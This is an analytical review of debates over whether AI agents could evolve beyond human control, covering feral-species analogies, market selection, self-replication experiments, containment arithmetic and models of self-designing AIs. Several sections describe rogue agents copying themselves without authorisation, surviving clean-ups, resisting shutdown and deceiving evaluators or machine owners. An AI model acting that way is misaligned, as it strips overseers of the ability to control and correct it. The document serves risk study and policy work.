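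Market competition raises a similar worry, which Boudry and Friederich address with historical examples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. Another difference is that a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas an agent that spread to strangers' computers might still serve its owner well. Customers would then have little reason to punish the company that sold it.

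### What escaped animals and plants become

Many domesticated species have escaped, and studying them may help show how much of the effect of human selection would last if people lost control of AI agents. In *Getting Back to Nature*, Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on feral animals and plants and found that they do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors.

Rice is a good example. Wild rice drops its seeds, and farmers bred plants that hold on to theirs until the harvest. Weedy rice in the United States descends from crop rice and still carries the crop's version of *sh4*, a key gene for holding on to seeds, but it drops its seeds again. Changes elsewhere in the genome restored seed dropping, and they differ between the two main groups of American weedy rice. In Southeast Asia, some weedy rice regained the trait at least partly by crossing with wild rice.

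Later work is consistent with this. *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories*, a study of feral cats on islands, notes that feral animals rarely return completely to an ancestral form. *The New Is Old*, a study of how weedy rice germinates, adds that life outside cultivation can activate gene variants that were silent in the crop.

Some changes that breeders made last a long time. Domestic mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and most studies find that feral populations have not regained the lost size. The dingo is an exception, but it has lived in the wild for at least 3,000 years. Traits from domestication can even be an advantage in the wild. Wolves acquired a gene for black coats from dogs, and it spread across a continent, possibly because it helps them survive.

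Tameness seems less durable. Feral roosters are more fearful, more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*, a paper on human evolution that draws on feral animals, reports that friendly social behaviour is among the features of domestication that reverse, apparently because it is more sensitive to the environment. Gering and colleagues caution that nobody has systematically separated learned changes from inherited ones, and that many studies compared feral animals with domestic populations they did not descend from.

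If feral agents followed the same pattern, they would keep abilities that were still useful outside, such as coding, and lose docility sooner. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, agents have no wild ancestor. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and struggle at slaughter because thousands of years of breeding never quite removed an instinct that predates domestication. In Boudry's view, AI systems never had that instinct. Second, agents with a frozen model would change less than animals do. A hen's genes can mutate in every generation, but docility trained into a model's weights would stay there as long as the lineage kept that model.

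Neither reason is conclusive. Human writing may serve as the wild ancestor, since language models learned patterns of self-interested behaviour from it that later training only suppresses. Today's research loops keep the model frozen, but a feral lineage would not have to. Copies that happened to run on a less docile model might spread faster than the rest.

### If agents escaped

Boudry finds it plausible that an escape is bound to happen sooner or later, by accident or through malice, and that feral agents would probably be very hard to eradicate. But Boudry does not think this would be the end of the world. The most likely result, in Boudry's view, is an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe. Well-behaved AI systems would help hunt the feral ones, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

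The comparison with parasites is the weaker part of this argument. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, so selection can restrain it. Agents would run on computers and would depend on people only as long as people were needed to power and repair the machines. Antivirus firms have mostly faced programs that, unlike these agents, do not redesign themselves.

That optimism is Boudry's own. Friederich has always been the more worried of the two about AI, and their joint paper makes no such forecast. They write that they cannot rule out an accidental release, or someone deliberately setting up a contest for survival among AI systems. If such a contest ran for many generations, they would expect it to produce agents that strive for dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger to human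 societies if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

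## The view that evolution can pass into open environments

Boudry and Friederich think the danger starts when agents escape from the people breeding them. Hendrycks, whose argument they were answering, thinks people could lose control of selection without any escape, while still building, selling and supervising the systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position in between, that people still do the breeding but that AI research is moving towards a situation in which nobody does.

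### Competition among developers

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied Lewontin's conditions to AI products in general, including those that cannot copy themselves. Variation arises because companies build different systems for different uses. Heredity occurs whenever a developer reuses a design or training method, or imitates a competitor. A design's fitness is how widely it spreads. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it fell behind, and Microsoft built its successor, Edge, on the technology underlying Google's Chrome. Chrome's design thus spread to a rival company's product, although no browser copied itself.

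Hendrycks expects this process to favour less constrained agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so he expects it to get better results and competitors to copy it. He also expects companies that keep checking their agents' work to lose ground to companies that save money by checking less. He calls the traits that spread this way selfish, meaning only that they help a system propagate at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

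The argument depends heavily on the consequences of getting caught. If customers leave or regulators impose large fines, the law-abiding agent does better, as in Boudry and Friederich's airline example. So competition favours bad behaviour mainly where nobody notices or punishes it.

An experiment from October 2026 fits this reading. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt a model had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote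 the prompts knew what the market charged for.

In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but each token the model wrote (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. Average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per answer, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Models get long multiplications right largely by writing out the steps, and the surviving prompts discouraged this with instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy did not fall in a control condition that removed agents at random, so the rewriting alone did not cause the drop.

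This supports Hendrycks in one respect, since selection produced agents that no customer would want even though no agent was scheming. But customers in the second market paid in full for wrong answers. Where errors cost money, selection produced accurate agents. The experiment was also closer to breeding than to an uncontrolled market, because the researchers' program made the copies and picked the parents by profit. Pilgrim and colleagues compare it to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

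### Evolvable AI and its two scenarios

Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't say that market competition already amounts to uncontrolled evolution.

Their breeder scenario covers most of what researchers do now. Their examples include Promptbreeder and AutoML-Zero. In AutoML-Zero, short programs built from basic mathematical operations evolved until they rediscovered core methods of machine learning. People set the selection criterion in both. In the ecosystem scenario, the variants that persist, spread, take resources or get around constraints leave more copies. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a long summary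 of the paper in The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues treat selfish behaviour as the default wherever multiplication, heredity, variability and selection occur together in an ecosystem. Their main evidence is Tierra and Avida, two digital worlds in which simple self-copying programs evolved parasites.

They don't think agents would need human-level intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals, which are far more complex, in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms by releasing oxygen. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, argues more generally that AI systems and people draw on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. The examples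 show that a replicator can do great damage without being clever, but they don't address Boudry's objection, which is about how quickly a new kind of replicator could become that dangerous.

Müller and colleagues accept that AI has not yet crossed two thresholds, self-maintenance and open-ended evolution. People still provide and repair everything that AI systems run on, and deployment policies limit how these systems evolve. The policy limit is weaker than it sounds, because one careless developer can choose a different policy. In April, they also wrote that no known agent could fully replicate itself, but GLM-5.2 has since completed the whole replication sequence in Anthropic's simplified tests.

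The paper also suggests that evolvable AI could become a "major transition", a rare reorganisation of life such as the step from single cells to multicellular bodies. The biologist Rob Brooks is sceptical in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), because growing complexity and new forms of cooperation also occur, on a smaller scale, in ordinary evolution. The risk doesn't depend on whether evolvable AI would be a major transition, since antibiotic-resistant bacteria are dangerous without being one.

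### Ready-made modules

Much of the worry about speed comes from how agents could acquire new abilities. Organisms gain them mostly through random mutations, but bacteria can also take up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could similarly identify a function it lacks for surviving or copying itself, search for public code that provides it, and add that code to itself. They also compare this to cancer, which switches on growth programs already in the body's genome.

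A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new function requires three changes to an agent's code. Each occurs by chance in one copy out of 1,000, and none helps without the others. One copy in a billion would have all three. If 10,000 agents each made one copy every three days, the expected wait would be 100,000 generations, or about 800 years. An agent that found a finished module could have the function the same day.

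Boudry estimates that a survival drive would take thousands or millions of generations to evolve. That estimate may not apply to abilities, because an agent can install public modules for tasks such as moving files and scheduling work. It could still apply to drives, because public code contains no module for a survival drive. The agent must also guess correctly what it lacks. Almost half of the edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine broke the agent, and an agent in the wild that installed the wrong module might have no archive of earlier versions to fall back on.

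### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer

Müller and colleagues write that some current techniques are "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario, and Boudry considers the Darwin Gödel Machine the most innovative of their examples. They stress that its open-ended exploration improves the system's ability to write code as well as its benchmark scores.

Boudry thinks people still control reproduction through the benchmarks they chose. He borrows a comparison from the chatbot Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is to Tierra as a corn breeder is to a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

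Boudry is right about selection, which rests on human-built tests even when hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. But agents now produce most of the variation themselves. This doesn't make a loop any less domesticated, but an agent that is good at rewriting its own code would keep that skill if it escaped. The phrase "edging closer" is therefore reasonable as a description of how much an escaped agent could do on its own, but misleading about who controls reproduction.

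Another letter in PNAS tried to make the distinction measurable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can replicate or create new instances on its own
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting itself
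- whether some selection pressure acts on it
- whether it has access to an environment, such as a command line or cloud computing

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the middle three, and its agents also have a command line, though only inside an isolated container. It lacks autonomous replication. Rana and Singh count both benchmarks and survival as selection pressures, so their test would identify an evolutionary loop without showing which kind of selection drives it. To find that out, an assessor would have to ask who can stop a variant from making copies.

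### How imperfect containment selects for escape

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population will select most strongly for the ability to evade the control. The standard example is antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones with less competition.

Suppose 10,000 rogue agents are running and 10 of them have a heritable trait that helps them survive a clean-up. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary agents but only 10% of the resistant ones. Between clean-ups, the survivors multiply tenfold, which would take about ten days if they doubled every three days.

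| Clean-up | Ordinary agents, before and after | Resistant agents, before and after | Share of all agents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,990 → 100 | 10 → 9 | 99% |
| Second | 1,000 → 10 | 90 → 81 | 92% |
| Third | 100 → 1 | 810 → 729 | 20% |

The measure hardly works by the third round, although nobody has changed it and no agent has learned anything. The next regrowth would bring the population to about 7,300 agents, nearly all resistant.

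Without the 10 resistant agents, the population would fall to a tenth of its size with every cycle and disappear after four or five clean-ups, even though each clean-up missed 1% of the agents. So an imperfect measure can work, but it fails if some variants can resist it and pass the resistance on. An agent that survives only because a technician overlooked one computer has no resistance to pass on, so its copies are as vulnerable as the rest.

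A larger population is also more likely to contain a resistant agent. If one copy in 10,000 gains the resistant trait by chance, the chance that at least one agent is resistant is 1% after 100 copies and 63% after 10,000. An imperfect clean-up can therefore succeed if it comes early, even if the same clean-up would fail a month later. Müller and colleagues say that human control over reproduction needs to be "absolute and complete". That is stricter than the argument requires for a small, slow-growing population. It may be about right for agents that can work out why their copies keep vanishing and adapt, since resistance would then no longer depend on rare accidents.

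Genetic engineers have faced the same containment problem. *From domination to partnership*, a paper on engineered microbes that clean up pollution, puts the escape rate of the best laboratory-tested containment system at about one in 100 billion. At that rate, around ten cells could be expected to escape from a litre of dense bacterial culture, which holds roughly a trillion. Yet in the few large field releases of engineered bacteria, the strains quickly declined or were absorbed into the local microbes, with no sign of runaway growth. Escape doesn't guarantee growth, but those bacteria had to compete with microbes long adapted to the same soil or water. Rogue agents would have no such established rivals, though they would face the computers' owners and whatever defences those owners had installed.

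### How far malware is a fair precedent

Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-spreading software. They have circulated since the 1980s, some are built to alter their own code, and billions of machines are exposed to them. Defenders have never eliminated this malware, but it has never taken over the internet either, so Boudry expects a similar stalemate with feral agents.

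However, people write most malware variants. In Boudry's account, a hacker designs a new virus, gains an advantage until defenders catch up, and then writes another. Viruses that alter their own code usually change their appearance but not what they do. By Boudry's own standard, then, most malware is domesticated, because human authors decide which designs to continue. The history of malware mostly shows people competing with other people, and it provides little evidence about what undirected selection could do with self-copying software.

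It still has some value as evidence, and part of it favours Boudry. Human malware authors can plan, read about the latest defences and borrow each other's code, which makes them much better designers than random mutation. If they have failed to win a lasting victory in forty years, blind evolution starting from similar programs would probably fail too. Size also helps defenders. A worm can be tiny, but a current large model needs so much computing power that Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects its covert spread to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change this.

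Other differences suggest the opposite. Most criminals want money or access to a particular target, and have no reason to maximise the number of surviving copies. The supply of new malware also depends on how many people want to write it and how much time they have. A lineage of agents could write variants around the clock on every machine it occupied, so its supply of new designs would grow with its population. The malware precedent is therefore good evidence that self-copying alone does not lead to disaster, but poor evidence about agents that also do the hacker's job. The long stalemate with malware is not entirely reassuring either, because defenders live with malware only because its damage is tolerable, and the damage from feral agents may not be.

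### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary for PNAS, arguing that the paper overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller and colleagues replied on July 2, pointing out that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They wrote that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution" but allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

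The concession matters because it means models can gain the ability to copy themselves without any history of competition among copies. They can do so because people trained them to be good at using computers. But exact copies of a model's weights, like exact copies of an agent, cannot evolve.

Hintze tested a way of copying that allows variation. Very small language models each wrote out a program that trained a new model, which then had to write out the same program. Of 60 offspring in the first three generations, 43 had an exact copy of the program, and the other 17 had mistakes that stopped it from working. Harmless mistakes passed down the generations when the program included comments, which the computer ignores. In further experiments, selection improved such models, but it also favoured more accurate copying, and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its error rate to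 zero. Reproducing by training a new model is still technically and economically infeasible for large models.

So the transition looks difficult if the weights have to evolve, but easier if only the agent's scaffold does, because an edit to a note or a tool takes a moment and every later copy can inherit it. Müller and colleagues are right that self-copying removes one obstacle, but the copies must also change for the transition to be complete. Many identical agents could still be very harmful, though a defence that worked against one would tend to work against all.

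Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is a good reason to doubt that current models deceive to help themselves survive. It is less relevant to the claim about leverage, because a person whom a model has fooled may hand over access whatever the reason for the deception.

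Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this principle tends to leave out what people lose by forgoing a technology, and blames it for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. But Boudry accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule.

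The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as dangerous, both distinguish it from breeding, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They still differ on these questions:

| Question | Müller and colleagues | Boudry |
|---|---|---|
| How close is uncontrolled evolution? | Perilously close, because agents can already copy themselves | Not close, because people still control reproduction |
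| Does the free sharing of models weaken that control? | Yes, selection by many users resembles ecology | No, many breeders are still breeders |
| Does breeding for intelligence make AI harder to control? | Yes, it closes the gap that control relies on | Not by itself, because intelligence brings no drive to escape |
| What would follow an escape? | Possibly the domination or replacement of humanity | An arms race that neither side wins for good |
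| How should governments act under uncertainty? | Prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible | Weigh the risks against the benefits lost through restriction |

The disagreement about how close such evolution is comes partly from measuring different things, so both sides' descriptions can be true. Boudry looks at who controls reproduction today, which has changed little, while Müller and colleagues look at what agents could do if that control failed, which is changing quickly.

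The policy proposals differ mostly in how much control they would impose before anything goes wrong. Müller and colleagues want developers to obtain human approval before an AI system is deployed or hosts itself, and to record where adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and merged models come from, as laboratories do with genetic material. Rana and Singh would add signed agent variants that developers can revoke, and a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves. These rules would work best on companies that already track their agents, and worst on anonymous users who download an open model and let a copy run uncontrolled.

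## The view that a rogue lineage would test and design its successors

The two sides in PNAS disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is, but both expect that, without human control, the variants that persist and spread would crowd out the rest. A capable agent could also select variants itself. It could copy its own code, change the copy, test it on some tasks, and delete it if it did worse. According to the self-design view, a rogue lineage would improve mainly in this way, and would not have to lose many members to find out which variant was better.

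The lineage would then have to contain its own evaluator, a test that agents build and run on their own variants. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an earlier version of this idea, a machine with a built-in search for the proofs it needs to judge its own rewrites. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, by contrast, the scores came from the researchers' evaluators.

### How slowly survival sorts variants

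The case for this view starts with how long selection takes when nobody directs it. Suppose two variants copy themselves at the same rate, but one survives each month with probability 0.90 and the other with probability 0.92. The better variant starts as 1% of the population, so there is one of it for every 99 of the other. Each month this ratio grows by a factor of 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022. The number of months until the two are equally common is

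$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(0.92/0.90)} \approx 209$$

That is more than 17 years. The same formula gives very different times for other advantages:

| Advantage of the rarer variant | Growth of its ratio to the other each month | Months from 1% to half the population |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with probability 0.92 instead of 0.90 | 1.022 | 209 |
| Never dies | 1.111 | 44 |
| Copies twice as fast | 2 | 6.6 |

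Even an agent that never died would need almost four years, because agents already survive nine months out of ten and better survival can add little. Copying speed has no such limit, so undirected selection would favor faster copying long before it favored a slightly sturdier design.

Each month in this example stands for one round of survival and copying. If agents faced the same 10% risk every day, the better variant would need 209 days. So the argument is strongest when agents run undisturbed for long periods, and weaker when something destroys many of them every day.

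### Why most good variants disappear

The calculation starts at 1% of the population, but a new variant starts as a single agent, and that agent may be unlucky. Biologists call such chance changes in a variant's frequency genetic drift. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found a rule for the probability $\pi$ that a single new variant eventually takes over a large population of constant size:

$$\pi \approx \frac{2s}{\rho^2}$$

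Here $s$ is the variant's advantage, so that it leaves $1+s$ descendants for every one the others leave, and $\rho^2$ is the variance in the number of descendants per individual. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule for a broad class of population models. In the standard textbook model, every member of the next generation picks a parent at random, and $\rho^2$ is about 1. The variant with the better survival rate has an $s$ of about 0.022, so its chance of taking over is about 4.4%, and it would have to arise more than 20 times, on average, to succeed once.

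Much of the loss of beneficial mutants happens early. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* gives a slightly beneficial mutant about a 37% chance of vanishing in its first generation, unless it also makes the whole population larger. The rule holds only for small advantages. Simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with 200,000 repeats for each advantage, matched it closely when the advantage was small and fell below it as the advantage grew.

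The figure of 96% also depends on how agents reproduce. *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* describes a model in which one cell's offspring can displace any other cell. In that model, a variant with the same advantage would die out about 98% of the time. Agents would probably do better. Suppose that 90% of ordinary agents survive each month and that one in nine of the survivors makes a copy, which keeps the population constant. Most agents then survive without copying themselves, so they leave exactly one successor and luck matters less ($\rho^2$ is about 0.2). A new variant with 92% survival would still die out 78% of the time.

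Drift matters much less while a population is growing. If every survivor made one copy a month, the new variant would die out only about 9% of the time. A recently escaped lineage might well be growing like this, but its better variants would still need 209 months to rise from 1% to half of the population, because growth makes a rare variant less likely to die out without increasing its advantage over the others.

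Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, compared evolution with human design. A gene that gives its bearers 3% more children takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000, and a single new copy of it has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. Traits that depend on each other spread even less easily. If gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to bearers of gene A, and 1% of the population has gene A, then B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. By contrast, a programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

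One reader replied that blind trials may still be worthwhile if each one takes little enough time and compute. This is a fair point about simulations, but it applies less to a rogue lineage. Copying files is quick, but finding out whether a copy survives a month takes a month, however much computing power the lineage has. A larger population can run more of these trials at once but can't shorten them.

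### What a test can and cannot detect

Tests are much quicker. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced and scored a new agent about every four hours. But a quick test may be too noisy to show which of two similar agents is better.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran agents built from three models and two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating every run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Differences remained even when the models were set to always pick the most likely next word. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text, and a small difference there could decide the outcome. In one pair, one agent first searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the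 whole folder and solved the task.

The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point gain would take about nine full runs of each agent. With the same noise per task, the standard deviation on 60 tasks would be about 4.3 points. An agent that was really five points better than its parent would then outscore it in only about 79% of single-run comparisons, and detecting the gain reliably would take about 12 runs of each agent. Small differences are therefore hard to detect on a 60-task benchmark too, but a lineage could finish those runs in hours or days, whereas comparing the two variants by survival would take years.

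A noisy test can also be useful. Suppose half of an agent's edits raise its true score by five points and the other half lower it by ten. With no test, the average child is 2.5 points worse than its parent. If the lineage instead runs parent and child once each on 60 tasks and keeps the child only if it scores higher, it would accept about 79% of the good edits and 5% of the bad ones, for an average gain of about 1.7 points per edit tried. The lineage would improve even if better agents had no more descendants than the rest, as in the hyperagent runs with randomly chosen parents.

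A lineage could also use survival as the test, by having its agents record which of them stopped running. To tell a survival rate of 92% from one of 90% in a single month, it would need records on about 3,200 agents of each design. It could then switch every agent to the better design at once instead of waiting 17 years for that design to spread. This is probably the strongest version of the self-design view, because it does not rely on a benchmark resembling the world. But it requires a large population whose members can report to each other, and nobody has observed such a population.

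### A mathematical theory of self-designing AIs

These calculations treat variants as fixed types, but an agent that redesigns itself may have children quite unlike it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. It replaces the small, random, reversible mutations of the usual biological models with an endlessly branching tree, in which each program designs its successors and no branch returns to an earlier program. Each program proposes particular successors with fixed probabilities that nobody controls. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

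What matters in the long run is the fitness of the whole lineage. Let $Z(t)$ be the size of a program's lineage after $t$ generations, counting the program itself as 1. The lineage exponent is

$$g = \lim_{t\to\infty} Z(t)^{1/t}$$

or the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation in the long run. Suppose one program has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while another program and all its descendants have fitness 1.5.

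| Generations | Lineage with fitness 3, then 1 | Lineage with fitness 1.5 throughout | Share held by the steady lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 53% |
| 10 | 3 | 57.7 | 95% |
| 20 | 3 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

The lineage exponents are 1 and 1.5. An evaluator that looked only at the first generation would choose the program with fitness 3, which is the wrong choice from the third generation on.

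Harris proves that a child's lineage exponent cannot exceed its parent's, since the parent's lineage includes everything that descends from the child. When the exponents exist for all programs, any branch whose exponent is below the founder's shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

In this model, fitness need not rise over time. Without changes between parent and child, selection always raises average fitness or leaves it the same. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the average rises from 1.5 to about 1.67 in one generation. But if every program also designs children that are 0.2 less fit than itself, the average falls to about 1.47. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor. Selection then has no effect, and if each program is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. A capable AI might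 still design a less fit successor because, as Harris notes, a temporary drop can be a step towards later success. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent showed such a drop.

### What an unaltered copy adds

Harris considers a condition called η-locking, in which every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself, so good designs are preserved even though bad ones still appear. If there is also an upper limit on the fitness any program can reach, average fitness converges to that limit and locked copies take over the population.

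Harris proves a much weaker guarantee under a weaker condition, that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a child at least as fit as itself. Average growth per generation then stays, in the long run, at or above η times the highest reachable fitness. If that fitness is 2 and η is 0.1, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2, so the population could shrink by 80% per generation.

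The theorem requires locking, which looks easy for software, but it also requires a locked copy to stay as fit as the original forever. On other people's computers, an unchanged agent's fitness could drop suddenly when defenders learned to recognise it. A rogue lineage could still benefit from keeping exact copies to go back to after a bad redesign, but this would not guarantee progress.

The theorem also needs the upper limit on fitness. Harris shows that without one, average fitness can grow without bound while a large part of the population continues to have no fitness, because a few extremely successful programs can produce many failures along with their successful children.

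### Selection for deception

Harris also asked what happens if people decide which AIs reproduce and an AI can gain from fooling them. In this version of the model, fitness is the sum of a part due to real ability and a part due to deceiving evaluators, each inherited independently. With η-locking and limited fitness, both parts converge to their maximum. If ability could earn an AI up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 3 more, the average would approach 13 units. Greater ability would not reduce deception, since each adds to reproduction separately.

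Boudry and Friederich argued that developers would notice selfish variants and remove them. Harris's result is compatible with this, because it assumes that deception is advantageous, which it wouldn't be if developers usually caught it. But the result shows that people who judge AIs by their own impressions could breed for deception even if no AI had a motive to deceive at the start.

Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on performance at a well-defined computational task instead of on human judgment. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but it would not stop reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in ways the designers did not intend. The Darwin Gödel Machine already handles reproduction in much this way.

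A rogue lineage would lack this safeguard, because nobody could choose the criterion. But people would still affect which agents survived. An owner who believed a program was harmless would leave it running, so deceiving people could again increase fitness. The lineage might test its own members on purely computational tasks, but it could not make the owners of the machines base their decisions on the results.

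The model's programs cannot communicate, cooperate, merge their code, or change how they design successors in response to what others are doing. A lineage that pooled its test results would do several of these things. The model is therefore better evidence that long-run growth is the right thing to measure than of how a real lineage would behave.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

In experiments for *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between an agent and its descendants. Their system resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine but chooses parents differently. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and the idea of a clade, an ancestor with all its descendants.

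The system rates an agent by the share of tests that its whole clade has passed. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 2 of 10 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 6 and 7. A looks like the better parent by its own score, but the system rates B higher because B's clade has passed 17 of 30 tests and A's has passed 10.

The program picks a parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agents are sometimes picked. As the budget runs out, the program narrows the ranges and concentrates on the clades that look best.

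The program also separates testing from reproduction. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every working child on a batch of tasks straight away, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after each task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. This lets it stop testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row. With 800 task attempts, its rule allows about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent were given 60 tasks.

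Wang and colleagues then checked how well each system's way of rating parents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They included SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that always builds on the best version so far. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no predictive value.

| How the system rates an agent | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
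|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Clade score (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.626 |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, an agent's own score explained only about 8% of the variation in how good its best descendant became. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from each clade score. These figures are weighted towards agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade score's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.512, only modestly ahead of SICA's 0.444, though on Polyglot it rises to 0.873. The clade score is probably the better guide, but how much better is uncertain.

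Its effect on the final agents was smaller. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had 800 task attempts.

| System | Best agent on SWE-bench | Processor time on SWE-bench | Best agent on Polyglot | Processor time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped by repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
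| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is 34 solved tasks to 32, well within the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The time saving is much clearer, although some of it comes from running tests and self-edits in parallel rather than from the clade score. In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of the tasks in a related benchmark it had not seen, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent.

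The researchers noticed that early results overrated many agents. Easy tasks finish sooner, so agents with only a few results tended to have too many easy ones among them. Many agents solved their first ten tasks, but their scores then dropped quickly as more results came in, and the bias had nearly gone after 50 results. A lineage that ran its own tests and trusted the early results would repeatedly promote agents whose first tasks happened to be easy.

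The clade score supports the self-design view in one respect, since a program can estimate from records which lines are worth continuing. But the score depends on people having made testing easy. Wang and colleagues reset the test environment every time and assume repeatable trials, meaning that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the task or what happened before. They point out that the original Gödel machine had only one life and could not repeat trials. A rogue lineage could reset a private test but not the outside world. An agent that failed there might alert a computer's owner, which would make every later attempt harder.

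### When the test and the world disagree

An internal test is also a proxy for survival. A lineage that tests its members on coding selects for coding ability, while the world still selects for survival, and the two may differ greatly. An agent that writes excellent code but needs twice as much memory might have far fewer machines to run on. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent's own score was a poor predictor even of its descendants' scores on the same tasks. There is still less reason to expect it to predict how long those descendants would keep running in environments unlike any of the tests.

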